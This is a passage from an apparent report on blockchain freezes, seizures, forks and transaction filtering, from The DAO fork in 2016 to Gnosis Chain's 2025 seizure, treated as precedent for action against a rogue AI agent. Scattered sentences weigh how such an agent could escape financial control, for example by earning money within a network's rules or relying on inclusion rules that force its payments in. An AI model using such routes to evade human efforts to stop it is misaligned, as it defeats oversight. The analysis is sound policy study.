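Two days before the freeze was due to start, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and a co-author warned on Hacking Distributed (2016) that it would let anyone cripple the network almost for free. Normally the sender pays for the gas a program uses even if it fails, so miners get paid for the work. Under the freeze, a miner would often have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the Dark DAO. If it did, she would have to leave it out of the block and collect no fee. The freeze could not have charged the sender for a failed transaction, because nodes on the old rules would have rejected the block.

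An attacker could therefore send a program that did a million pointless calculations and called the Dark DAO on its last line. She could offer a very high fee so that miners would pick her program first, and she would never have to pay it. Enough of these programs would leave most blocks empty. The freeze would still hold, but hardly anyone could use Ethereum. Those who described this attack worried less about the thief than about speculators, who might bet on a fall in the price of ether and then cause one.

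Miners could not reliably screen out such programs by reading them, because a program can disguise the address it will call or wait until a certain block number to call it. In general, the only way to find out what a program does is to run it, and the attacker wants to make miners do that work.

Lange (2016) confirmed the problem the same day in *Security Alert*, on Ethereum's official blog, and rated it severe and highly likely to occur. He pointed out that there was no rush, since no money could leave before 14 July, and that miners could avoid the danger by voting no. Miners changed their votes within hours, the freeze never took effect, and the developers withdrew the release.

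Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) concluded from this that even a majority of miners could not exclude transactions on Ethereum based on what those transactions do when run, since anyone could punish the miners with the same attack. The post concedes that miners can still filter by features that take little computation to check, such as the sender's address. This exception matters for an intervention against one actor, because miners could have blacklisted a thief, or an AI agent, who sent payments from a known account without running any code. Filtering was difficult in this case because the money was inside a contract that any program could call indirectly.

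The failure also left fewer choices. Hacking Distributed estimated that The DAO's investors stood to lose between 30% and all of their money without a fork. It described a hard fork as the cleanest and most secure solution technically, but declined to say whether it was right.

### A coin vote at short notice

On 15 July, with less than a week left, Wilcke's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced the plan for a hard fork. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind much of Ethereum's development, nor any other single body could decide. The developers of Geth, the Foundation's version of the Ethereum software, would instead follow the result on Carbonvote, a website where holding more ether gave people more votes.

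Developers counted the votes at block 1,894,000. Ethereum was adding about 6,000 blocks a day, so the count came only about a day after the announcement. The fork received 87% of the votes cast, but holders of the great majority of ether did not vote. Futurism wrongly reported that 87% of ether holders had voted for the fork.

Bitcoin Magazine questioned whether Carbonvote was a suitable way to decide, since Buterin had earlier called it an informal tool for seeing "which way the wind is blowing". The magazine accused the Foundation and the core developers of pushing through their own agenda, but accepted that they had acted in good faith. It worried that Ethereum now visibly depended on that good faith.

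The vote formally decided only Geth's default setting. Operators who updated Geth joined the fork unless they started the program with an extra option to refuse it. Defaults strongly influence what people do, especially when they have only a few days to act. Miners then chose which chain to extend. On 20 July, Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of them were mining on the forked chain.

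### What changed at block 1,920,000

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change". The rules for transactions, programs and blocks stayed the same. The new software contained a list of 116 accounts, made up of The DAO, all its child DAOs and a side account for each. At the start of block 1,920,000, nodes moved all the ether in these accounts to a new contract called WithdrawDAO, without a signed transaction authorising the transfer.

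WithdrawDAO did little except give refunds. An investor with 10,000 DAO tokens could hand them in and receive 100 ether, the price that early investors had paid. A trustee could withdraw the remainder and distribute it in complicated cases. By the time of Buterin's announcement, investors had collected about 4.5 million ether.

The Ethereum fork moved about 12 million ether but did not reverse any transactions. Most of the ether came from the Whitehat DAO, where the friendly hackers had put it for safekeeping. The attacker's transactions are still on Ethereum's ledger, as is every other payment from the 33 days between the theft and the fork. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of the network's current specification, lists a single change, the transfer of ether from the listed accounts to WithdrawDAO. Press reports often wrongly described the fork as winding back the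 blockchain. Fortune (2016), for example, called it "a full rollback of the malicious DAO transactions" and incorrectly said it removed about 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts.

Ethereum's 2016 fork was a seizure, much like the one Sui's validators carried out in 2025, rather than a rollback. A rollback to 17 June would have discarded about 200,000 blocks and undone a month of everyone's transactions. Ethereum could limit the seizure to 116 accounts only because the stolen ether had not moved. If the attacker had sold it on an exchange, the developers would have had to choose between taking coins from innocent buyers and letting the thief keep the proceeds.

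### Why the old chain survived

Supporters hoped the old chain would die once most people had left it. It survived as Ethereum Classic, partly because the intervention was a hard fork. In 2010, Bitcoin's old nodes switched to the corrected chain as soon as it was longer, but Ethereum's old nodes never followed the majority's chain because they rejected the unsigned transfers in block 1,920,000.

The old chain also needed miners, but not many. If the remaining 15% had all stayed on it, they would at first have found a block about every hundred seconds instead of every fourteen. Ethereum's software made mining a little easier after each slow block, so the pace would soon have recovered. Nobody had to write new software to keep the old chain running, because Geth had an option to refuse the fork.

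Some people wanted the old chain to keep running. Ethereum Classic's Declaration of Independence presented it as the original Ethereum, "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Supporters gave up little by holding to this principle, since they kept their coins on the new chain too. Exchanges began to trade the old chain's coins under the symbol ETC. Once those coins had a price, miners could earn money from the old chain whether or not they cared about the principle.

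The Foundation did not try to suppress the old chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, published six days after the split, Buterin (2016) committed the Foundation's resources to the new chain but wrote that the Foundation had never opposed other networks based on Ethereum's code. Much of the post is about replay attacks, a danger to ordinary users. Accounts and transaction formats were identical on the two chains, so a signed payment on one was usually valid on the other. If a customer paid a shop 10 ether on the new chain, the shop could copy the signed message to the old chain and also collect 10 of the customer's old coins. Buterin advised people who wanted to use their old coins to move them to a separate account first, using a contract built for the purpose.

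The split also helped the attacker. The intervention took away the attacker's coins only on the chain that most people had chosen. Nodes on the old chain never ran the transfer, so the 3.6 million coins stayed in the Dark DAO there, and the attacker could withdraw them once the waiting period was over.

### A broken rule and an unwelcome result

Bitcoin and Ethereum both reversed transactions that were, strictly speaking, valid. Every Bitcoin node in August 2010 checked the overflow payment and accepted it. Unlike Ethereum's users, Bitcoin's users all agreed on what the rule should have been. They had bought or mined their coins on the understanding that there would only ever be 21 million, and the new coins threatened to make everyone's holdings worthless.

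Unlike Bitcoin, Ethereum had no broken rule to repair. The network had run The DAO's program correctly, and the loss fell on The DAO's investors. The fork left the rules unchanged and transferred one actor's gains to others. By the Ethereum Classic founders' standard, Bitcoin's fix would have been an acceptable repair, while Ethereum's was a bailout.

Ethereum's fork is therefore the better precedent for action against a rogue AI agent, which might well obtain its money without exploiting any fault in the network. The fork shows that a large permissionless network can single out one actor's money. But neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum excluded anyone from using the network. The DAO's attacker could have opened a new Ethereum account immediately, and the developers needed only the Dark DAO's address, not the attacker's identity. Cutting off an agent would require validators to keep identifying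 its new accounts, which nobody attempted in 2010 or 2016.

Both networks were also small enough for a few people to steer. In 2010, knightmb reported that his wife's home computer had found two of the first blocks on Bitcoin's corrected chain. Nakamoto could announce a rule in the evening and have miners with most of the computing power following it by morning. All the ether in existence was worth about a billion dollars in mid-2016, judging by Hacking Distributed's estimate that a 10% fall in the price wiped out $100 million. The developers who proposed the fork also wrote the software that most people would run, and could use a single blog to tell miners and exchanges what to do.

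The networks' small size probably gave them more reason to intervene, as well as making it easier. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so its collapse threatened Ethereum's reputation when the network had few other prominent projects. Both networks have since grown much larger, and their communities have declined to reverse other large losses. Intervention was difficult even in 2016, when the attacker held nearly a twentieth of all ether and could not move it for a month. Ethereum's first attempt failed, and its second split the network in two.

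## When the largest networks declined to act

Sixteen months after the Ethereum community recovered The DAO's ether, the owners of another large sum lost access to it, but this time the community did not intervene. Opponents of intervention also prevailed after two large exchange thefts, of bitcoin in 2019 and ether in 2025.

### Parity's deleted library

The software company Parity offered wallets that needed several people's signatures to make a payment. Each wallet was a small smart contract that relied on one shared program, called a library, for most of its code. In November 2017, a user became the library's owner through an oversight in its setup and then deleted it. The wallets still pointed to the deleted library, so nobody could move the ether inside them.

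The accident locked about 514,000 ether in 587 wallets, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Evolving Debate Over EIP 999*. The coins were worth roughly $150 million at the time and over $320 million five months later. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, a Parity developer, proposed a hard fork to restore the library in a patched form that nobody could claim or delete. The announcement, *EIP-999* (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999), led to a long argument on an Ethereum forum.

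In principle, unfreezing the Parity wallets was an easier case than The DAO because there was no thief to fight and the change was simple to write. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* quoted a supporter named Johnson, who favoured recovering lost money if it cost little relative to the sum, the owner was clear and the money was definitely stuck. Johnson thought the Parity wallets met all three conditions.

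One opponent asked on the *EIP-999* thread whether someone who lost a much smaller sum through a similar mistake would also be entitled to a fork. That commenter would have preferred general rules for recovering funds, which an earlier proposal, EIP-867, had tried to set. Another thought that anyone with the power to choose who benefits would attract bribes, and pointed out that Parity had a great deal to gain. A third objected that the fork would take value from everyone else who held ether, since permanently lost coins make the remaining ones scarcer.

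The proposal also risked another split. One opponent promised on the *EIP-999* thread to maintain a chain without the change, which was plausible because Ethereum Classic had split off less than two years earlier. An informal coin vote, which Schoedon did not endorse, went against the proposal, and Ethereum's developers never adopted it.

Two differences from 2016 probably mattered more than any of these arguments. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, while the Parity wallets held about half of one percent, so most users had little at stake in the Parity case. The DAO's investors also had a deadline, whereas the Parity ether was frozen, so supporters of a recovery could never argue that it had to happen immediately.

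### A few hours in May 2019

On 7 May 2019, the exchange Binance announced that hackers had taken 7,000 bitcoins, worth over $40 million. Tech Brew (2019) put this at about 2% of the exchange's bitcoin. Less than an hour after the announcement, developer Jeremy Rubin suggested a way to undo the theft.

Binance still had the keys to the addresses the thieves had emptied. It could sign a new transaction that spent the same coins and gave them to miners as fees. That transaction would be invalid on the existing chain, where the thieves had already moved the coins, but valid on a branch starting just before the theft. If miners with most of the computing power built that branch, it would overtake the existing chain and they would collect the 7,000 bitcoins.

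The proposed new branch of the Bitcoin blockchain would have taken all the stolen coins from the thieves and given them to miners, so Binance would have recovered nothing. Cryptonewz's *This Bitcoin Debate is Now Hotter than Binance Hack* quotes Changpeng Zhao, Binance's chief executive, explaining that the branch would keep everyone else's transactions and pay miners about 300 bitcoins a block. A block normally earned 12.5 new bitcoins plus fees. At Zhao's rate, the stolen coins would have paid for about 23 blocks, or roughly four hours of mining.

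The offer would have become less attractive to miners with every hour they waited, because they would have had more blocks to replace. The thieves could also have made a counter-offer by paying fees from the 7,000 bitcoins, which they controlled on the existing chain.

Zhao at first said that Binance could probably carry out the re-org "within the next few days", but worried about Bitcoin's credibility. CryptoGlobe's *CZ Binance Has Decided Not to Pursue the Re-Org Approach* (2019) reported that he dropped the idea at 05:20 UTC on 8 May. He had consulted people including Rubin and Jihan Wu, a co-founder of the mining company Bitmain. FXStreet's *Binance Decides Not to Pursue the Re-Org Approach* (2019) reproduces the list Zhao published, with revenge and deterrence as pros and damage to Bitcoin's credibility as a con. Binance paid for the loss from a reserve fund.

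The Binance case is weaker evidence of Bitcoin's immutability than it may seem. Binance withdrew the request overnight, so miners never had to decide whether to take the money. The stolen sum was also only about 0.04% of all bitcoins. Quartz's *Binance's bitcoin hack and Project Libra* (2019) described the theft as apparently too small to justify action, and reported that Rubin wanted the community to agree on a procedure before a catastrophic theft occurred.

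### Bybit and the price of a rollback

A much larger theft occurred in February 2025, when hackers believed to be North Korean stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) puts the loss at more than 400,000 coins, including tokens that represent staked ether. Bybit disclosed the theft within hours.

Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX who claimed to own a lot of ether, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support a rollback. DL News thought Hayes was probably joking, but he argued that the community had already "voted no on immutability in 2016" and could do so again. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said that Bybit had also asked the Ethereum Foundation whether the network would consider a rollback, and that the community should decide.

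Ethereum's developers and users rejected the idea of a rollback almost at once. The core developers objected that it would override the network's decentralization, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum 'Roll Back' Suggestion Has Sparked Criticism. Here's Why It Won't Happen* (2025), and one user asked what the point of ether was if people could just change the rules. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* denied that any serious person in the community had proposed it. No rollback took place, and Bybit covered its customers' losses.

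Ethereum's validators could agree to restart from an earlier state, as operators on other networks have done, so CoinDesk overstated the obstacle when it reported that Ethereum "technically can't" roll back because its ledger records account balances. But Ethereum blocks normally become final within about fifteen minutes, so by the time anyone had discussed the theft, a rollback would have required validators to override their own software's record of what was settled.

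The greater obstacle to a rollback is the programs that people have built on the ledger. In 2010, most payments on Bitcoin's abandoned chain went back into the waiting pool and later took effect as before. On today's Ethereum, many transactions are instructions to programs, and their results depend on earlier transactions. A signed order to sell ether at the market price would execute at a different price if validators replayed it a day later.

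Suppose a user deposits 100 ether in a bridge, receives 100 tokens on another network, and sells them. If Ethereum then rolls back to the day before the deposit, she has her 100 ether again. The other network does not roll back, so the buyer still holds the 100 tokens, but ether no longer backs them.

Lending has a similar problem. A lending contract automatically sells a borrower's collateral if its price falls too far. A rollback would undo the sale and restore the loan, but the market price would still be low. If the price had kept falling after the sale, the collateral might no longer cover the debt, and the lenders would take a loss that the sale had prevented. With about 7,200 blocks a day, reversing even a few hours of such transactions would leave many people with claims against one another.

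A seizure like the one in 2016 would have avoided this damage, but the Bybit thieves could move the coins at any time, unlike The DAO's attacker.

The sums involved make it hard to believe that communities respond to dollar losses alone:

| Case | Coins | Value at the time | Share of all coins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | About $60 million | 4–5% | Seizure |
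| Parity, 2017 | 514,000 ether | About $150 million | About 0.5% | No action |
| Binance, 2019 | 7,000 bitcoins | Over $40 million | About 0.04% | No action |
| Bybit, 2025 | Over 400,000 ether and staked ether | About $1.5 billion | Under 0.5% | No action |

The Bybit thieves took about 25 times as much money as The DAO's attacker, but a far smaller share of the network's ether. Four cases are too few to show that this share determined whether a network intervened, particularly as the only case that ended in a seizure was also the earliest and the one where a seizure was easiest to carry out.

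### Buterin's case against outside causes

Buterin gave a general argument against rescues in a 2023 essay about restaking, which lets validators pledge coins already locked up on Ethereum as security for other services. He accepted that validators could take extra risks with their own money, but objected to services that count on Ethereum's community to fork the chain if something goes wrong.

Buterin wanted the community to use emergency forks only as a last resort against attacks on Ethereum itself. Anyone can check whether a block follows Ethereum's rules, but people may never agree on a disputed price or a political event. If the community had to settle such questions by choosing between chains, each dispute could cause a split, and each rescue would encourage other services to expect the same.

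Buterin's argument was not about AI agents, but it would make a fork against one hard to justify, because identifying the agent would depend on facts outside the ledger. A supporter of the fork would have to argue that some threats are serious enough to justify the risk of a split.

### Leaving out Tornado Cash

Ethereum's operators have been more willing to refuse transactions than to rewrite the ledger. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first time a government had sanctioned a smart contract of this kind. Nobody could delete the program, but operators could choose whether to keep processing its transactions.

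In September 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, most of whom soon stopped assembling their own blocks. Specialist firms called builders choose the transactions and offer finished blocks through intermediaries called relays. The validator whose turn it is picks a block, usually the one that pays best, without seeing its contents. Many relays were American businesses, and several began to reject blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions.

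Soon after Ethereum switched to validators, Flashbots, the largest of these firms, relayed at least 23% of blocks. The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions* reported that none of Flashbots' 19,436 blocks included a Tornado Cash transaction. By 14 October, relays that filtered such transactions supplied more than 51% of daily blocks, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*.

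Even so, the transactions kept getting through, because one willing block producer is enough. Let p be the share of producers who refuse a payment, and suppose that the network picks each producer at random. The payment has to wait for at least one block. With probability p that block's producer refuses it, and the wait starts again. The expected wait W, in blocks, is therefore

W = 1 + pW, which gives W = 1/(1 − p).

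At twelve seconds a block, this works out as follows:

| Share refusing | Expected wait in blocks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 24 seconds |
| 80% | 5 | 1 minute |
| 90% | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 100% | No limit | Never included |

Buterin used the 80% case to reassure other developers in August 2022, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* Measured delays were even shorter. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of how block producers profit from ordering transactions, found a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others.

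The filters also let some forbidden transactions through at every relay that promised to follow the sanctions. When the Treasury added new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots took two days to update its list, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023).

Leaving a transaction out of one's own blocks is much milder than refusing to build on other validators' blocks that include it. Validators who filtered Tornado Cash transactions still voted for blocks that contained them. In *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*, Haig quotes Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the crypto company Gnosis, who warned that if the filtering majority stopped voting for such blocks, its chain would win and the transactions would be excluded completely.

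Later evidence is mixed. Brownworth and colleagues found that the weekly share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. But when a US court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders began to filter, and two builders then accounted for over half of the blocks that still included the mixer's transactions. Access that depends on so few builders is fragile. If 80% of producers refuse the transactions, the expected wait is five blocks. If a builder with another 10% joins them, the wait doubles to ten, and if the remaining 10% also refuse, the transactions stop.

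Validators changed their behaviour less than builders did. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), which summarises further results from the same research, looked at the ten largest validating businesses up to December 2023. The top two, which together had about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions even though those blocks paid 15 to 23% less in fees. The researchers concluded that the transactions kept going through because validators acted on principle rather than for profit.

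The sanctions had a much larger effect on the mixer's users. Brownworth and colleagues found that transaction volume fell by about 72%, even though anyone willing to wait a few seconds could still use the service. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a court had ruled against them, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that activity had not recovered by June. People stayed away because they feared being prosecuted or having their coins refused elsewhere, but a rogue AI agent would have less reason to fear prosecution.

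### Rules that force transactions in

Ethereum's developers responded to the filtering by designing a rule to make it harder. Under EIP-7805, known as FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists), sixteen randomly chosen validators would each publish a list of waiting transactions for every block. The builder would have to include the listed transactions, and other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left them out without a valid reason, such as a lack of space.

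A payment would then need only one of the sixteen validators to list it. If 90% of all validators refused to list the payment, all sixteen would refuse with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%. The expected wait would fall from ten blocks to 1/(1 − 0.19), or about 1.2.

FOCIL is not yet active. In late 2025, developers moved it out of Glamsterdam, the next Ethereum upgrade, and then chose it as a main feature of the following one, Hegotá, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* set 31 August 2026 as the target date for a first test network. The *Hegotá* page on Ethereum's website lists the upgrade as expected in the second quarter of 2027, with no confirmed date. Until then, whoever produces a block can exclude any transaction from it, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026).

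The rule would protect an AI agent's payments as well as a dissident's. Operators could no longer quietly exclude the agent by leaving its payments out of their blocks. Most validators would have to agree to stop enforcing the lists for its address, which is much closer to an open decision by the whole network.

### Malware that robs no one on the chain

A rogue agent might use a blockchain because it is hard to shut down, rather than for money, and criminals have already done this. *Bitcoin's Greatest Feature Is Also Its Existential Threat* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2021) discusses a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, whose operators used Bitcoin's ledger to keep control of it if the authorities took down their servers. The operators weren't stealing from Bitcoin's users, and no fork followed.

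Other people had put illegal pornography and leaked classified documents on the same ledger more than five years earlier, and the community had left that material in place too. Raghavan and Schneier suggest that none of this threatened powerful institutions enough for them to demand its removal. They write that legal coercion had never caused a fork up to 2021.

In 2025, Google's security researchers reported that North Korean hackers were using smart contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain to help spread malware, but neither network forked in response.

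These cases resemble that of a rogue AI agent more closely than the thefts do, because the victims are mostly outside the network. They suggest that a community will tolerate considerable harm to outsiders, especially when stopping it would mean changing the shared ledger. But they are weak evidence of how a community would respond to a much greater danger, because no botnet has threatened the lives of the people who run the network.

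### What could change the pattern

A loss that threatened the whole network would be the clearest test of Ethereum's reluctance to fork. In *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus*, a reply to Buterin's essay, Delphi Digital agrees that applications should not grow so large that their failure would force a fork, but doubts that only restaking could cause this. Its example is stETH, a token that represents ether staked through a service called Lido. In 2023, stETH accounted for about 31% of staked ether and was worth 5.5% of all ether, a slightly larger share than The DAO's attacker took. Delphi asks whether Ethereum would fork if a bug let somebody create stETH at will. Many validators would lose money, so they would have a strong reason to support a fork.

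Buterin's argument doesn't rule out repairing a fault in the network's own rules, as Bitcoin did in 2010. An AI agent that exploited such a fault would probably lose its gains quickly. An agent that earned or stole its money without breaking the network's rules would be much safer.

Governments could also force a split. Raghavan and Schneier imagine China cutting off miners who process banned content, which would leave one Bitcoin network inside the country and another outside. They think such a split would be ruinous because a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. If a network broke into ten equal parts, each would be worth a hundredth of the original, and all ten together would be worth a tenth. This rule is only a rough guide to the price of a coin, but the prospect of losing most of Bitcoin's value would give its community a strong reason to resist or to find a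 quieter compromise.

Pressuring block builders would be easier than forcing a fork, at least on Ethereum before FOCIL. The 2023 court ruling led several large builders to filter Tornado Cash, a privacy service with many defenders. A clear order against addresses known to belong to a dangerous AI would probably lead more of them to filter. But any of the validators who kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions, at some cost to themselves, could still build a block that included the AI's payment.

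## Freezes, seizures and rollbacks on smaller networks

Ethereum's community has not seized anyone's coins since The DAO fork. On smaller networks, freezes and seizures have become a common response to large thefts, and most of these interventions are recent.

| Date | Network | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | VeChain | Freeze of 469 addresses |
| October 2022 | BNB Chain | Halt, then a freeze |
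| May 2025 | Sui | Freeze of two accounts, then a seizure of about $162 million |
| November 2025 | Berachain | Halt, then a freeze |
| November 2025 | Sonic | Freeze |
| November and December 2025 | Gnosis Chain | Freeze, then a seizure of $9.4 million |
| December 2025 | Flow | Halt, then restrictions on 1,060 addresses |
| April 2026 | Arbitrum | Freeze of over 30,000 ether |
| August 2026 | Cronos, Harmony | Rollbacks |
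| September 2026 | Core | Hard fork without a rollback |

The list is incomplete (it omits a seizure by the Cosmos Hub in September 2026), and older cases are easier to miss. Still, only two of the listed networks intervened before 2025, and nine did so in the year and a half after May 2025.

Anyone can open an account on these networks, as on Ethereum. But most have far fewer operators, and usually a company or foundation writes the software and knows how to reach the operators.

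### BNB Chain's nineteen validators

BNB Chain grew out of the exchange Binance, and in 2022 it consisted of two linked blockchains. On 6 October that year, an attacker stole funds from the bridge between them.

A bridge of this kind pays out coins on one chain when it receives proof that somebody deposited them on the other. The proof is a path through a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The software should have recomputed every hash along the path and compared the last one with a hash it already trusted. Bybit traced the theft to a step at which the software ignored the right-hand branch of the tree, which let the attacker attach a fake deposit there without invalidating the proof. The bridge paid out 2 million BNB, the network's coin, worth about $570 million at the time.

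Nobody could shut the network down alone. In a statement the next day, BNB Chain (2022) said its team had contacted validators "one by one". It said that 26 of the 44 validators were active and that their different time zones had delayed the halt. According to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, 19 of the 26 agreed to stop, which left too few to keep the network running.

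Hours later, the validators installed an update and restarted the network. The developers had added the attacker's address to a publicly readable blacklist in the software. This froze most of the money, which the attacker had not yet moved to other networks.

BNB Chain also promised in its statement that coin holders would vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds and whether to destroy other coins to offset those that had escaped. They would also vote on rewards of $1 million for each serious bug researchers found and on a bounty of up to 10% of any money recovered. But the blacklist took effect before the vote on freezing, so holders could only confirm the freeze or lift it.

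Zak Cole, an engineer at the trading platform Slingshot Finance, told Blockworks that the speed of BNB Chain's halt was "kind of sketchy". Cole thought stopping a chain should take a huge amount of coordination among validators who, ideally, nobody can identify. BNB Chain's validators are publicly known because coin holders elect them. Coinbase, a large American exchange, ran one. Cole proposed letting anyone become a validator without an election, which would also make it much harder to contact all the validators in an emergency.

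### Freeze first, vote later

VeChain had followed the same order three years earlier. On 13 December 2019, a thief took about $6.6 million of VET, the network's coin, from a wallet belonging to the VeChain Foundation. Two days later VeChain released new software with a blocklist, and its validators, known as Authority Masternodes, put it into effect. By 22 December the validators had blocked 469 addresses and frozen about 727 million VET, according to a VeChain announcement from that day quoted by CryptoSlate. Coin holders had not yet voted on whether to keep the blocklist and destroy the coins.

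VeChain later disputed Bybit's description of this as a hidden power to freeze funds, saying that validators enforce the list and the community authorised it by vote, so no administrator can use it alone. Elem and Talmon think it matters a great deal who holds the power, because two networks may be able to freeze the same account but give that power to very different people. In 2019, though, the victim of the theft was the network's own foundation, and the freeze was already in force when the holders' vote was announced.

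Sui's intervention in May 2025 also began without a vote. A hacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Sui, by exploiting an arithmetic error and using fake tokens to distort prices. Validators froze two of the hacker's accounts, which held about $162 million. Sui's software had contained the freezing function since April 2023, but Bybit found that the public only learned of it when validators used it against the hacker.

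The freeze stopped the hacker from spending the money but did not return it. Cetus therefore asked for a vote on a seizure, and the Sui Foundation organised one. It opened on 27 May, five days after the theft, and could run for up to a week. A smart contract recorded each validator's vote and weighted it by stake. Validators could not change their votes. Ordinary holders could not vote directly, but they could move their stake to a validator who had voted the way they wanted.

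The vote closed early, once the outcome was certain, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. This made a split like Ethereum's unlikely. Even if all the remaining stake had opposed the seizure, it would have been far too little to confirm blocks on a separate chain.

A software upgrade then moved the money, without the hacker's signature, to a wallet that needed four of its six keys to sign any payment. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each, so moving the money required two of the three. The Foundation promised to sign only if one of the others was unable to.

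The Sui Foundation left its own stake out of the count "to maintain neutrality", but it had agreed to lend Cetus money to help repay users, and it ran the vote and held two of the keys. According to Bybit, the episode started a heated debate over whether projects like Sui are really decentralized or are centralized organisations that keep their records on many computers. The Defiant compared the vote to the dispute over The DAO.

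The vote gives the seizure a stronger mandate than Ethereum's in 2016, when most ether holders did not take part and the count came a day after the announcement. But validators voted after the money had been frozen, while its rightful owners were waiting for it. A "no" would have left it frozen or obliged validators to release it to the thief. Opponents of the freeze had no chance to vote against it beforehand.

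### One theft, several networks

On 3 November 2025, an attacker stole about $128 million from Balancer, an exchange whose smart contracts ran on many networks. Other exchanges had copied its code, and the attack worked on some of them too. Several communities therefore faced similar thefts at the same time and responded differently.

Berachain's own exchange, BEX, was one of the copies. About $12 million was stolen from its pools before validators halted the whole network. The team called the halt "purposeful" in The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). It said a rollback would take more than a simple hard fork because the stolen money was not all in BERA, the network's own coin.

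Ethereum's 2016 fork moved only ether, and the ledger itself records how much ether each account holds. For other tokens, the smart contract that issued them records who owns what. To take such tokens back, developers have to alter or block the records of each contract involved. Some tokens also represent money held on another network, which a fork cannot move.

Berachain's *Bera Geth v1.011602.6* (2025), the release notes for the new software, describes a hard fork called Prague3 that stopped the exploiter from taking users' funds and froze the contracts holding BEX's deposits. The notes mark the upgrade as required for all operators.

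Many Berachain validators had installed the hard fork binary by the end of the first day, but the network stayed down. According to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025), the main obstacle by then was the firms whose servers connect wallets and apps to the network. These firms produce no blocks, but Berachain did not want to restart until they had upgraded too.

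The person holding the $12 million ran a trading bot that profits from the order of transactions. The operator claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions, and offered to sign transactions returning the money before the network restarted. crypto.news reported that Berachain recovered the full amount after negotiations. The halt and the freeze probably helped, since the operator had little use for tokens they could not move.

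Nine days after the theft, Berachain ended the freeze with another hard fork, Prague4, which *Bera Geth v1.011607.0* (2025) describes as an essential upgrade for operators. Lifting a freeze in the network's shared rules takes a hard fork because it permits something those rules forbid. On Sui, where each validator keeps its own list, lifting a freeze only requires enough validators to delete the entry.

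Berachain's pseudonymous co-founder, Smokey The Bera, acknowledged that the halt might be "contentious" and that the network was less decentralized than Ethereum, but thought protecting users' deposits was the responsible choice. Most public reaction was favourable. ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of crypto thefts, praised the halt. Ignas, a pseudonymous analyst, called it the right decision and saw nothing to gain from pretending to be decentralized.

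Sonic, another network affected by the attack, tried to avoid a halt by freezing the attacker's accounts. The freeze blocked transfers from those accounts, but many tokens also let their owner authorize a different account to move them by signing a message, which does not require a transaction from the owner's account. Elem and Talmon report that the attacker signed such permissions and used an unfrozen account to take most of the money.

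StakeWise, a staking service, recovered $20.7 million of the money without help from validators. It issues tokens that represent its customers' staked coins, and a committee of seven parties had emergency powers over them. The committee destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet and created replacements at an address controlled by StakeWise's DAO (decentralized autonomous organization). Afterwards the team asked its token holders to vote on giving up the power. Such seizures are possible even on a network whose operators refuse to intervene, but only if the token's issuer has kept the power to make them.

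### Gnosis Chain's penalties

Gnosis Chain, which uses Ethereum's proof-of-stake design, went furthest in responding to the Balancer theft. In November, the board that governs its bridge temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving the network. Validators also adopted a soft fork that froze about $9.4 million of the stolen money. On 12 December, Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at Gnosis, announced on the network's forum that returning the money would require a hard fork.

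Operators had ten days to install the software. The fork took effect on 22 December and moved the money out of the attacker's control. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* described the plan as rewriting the blockchain's recent history, but Schommers said the changes did not affect the chain's history and so left its "fundamental immutability" intact. Schommers was right about the history, because the fork was a seizure, like Ethereum's in 2016, and discarded no blocks. But many objectors cared more about whether a majority could take an account's money without its owner's signature.

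Schommers also warned that nodes that did not follow the majority's chain "will get penalized". The day after the fork, in a post quoted by HODL FM, Gnosis Chain said its community of operators had decided to carry out the fork and told the remaining operators to act "to avoid penalties".

The network's normal rules apply these penalties automatically. A validator whose node still runs the old software gets stuck at the fork and stops voting for the majority's blocks. The upgraded nodes treat it as if it were offline, so it earns no rewards and pays a small fine for each missed vote.

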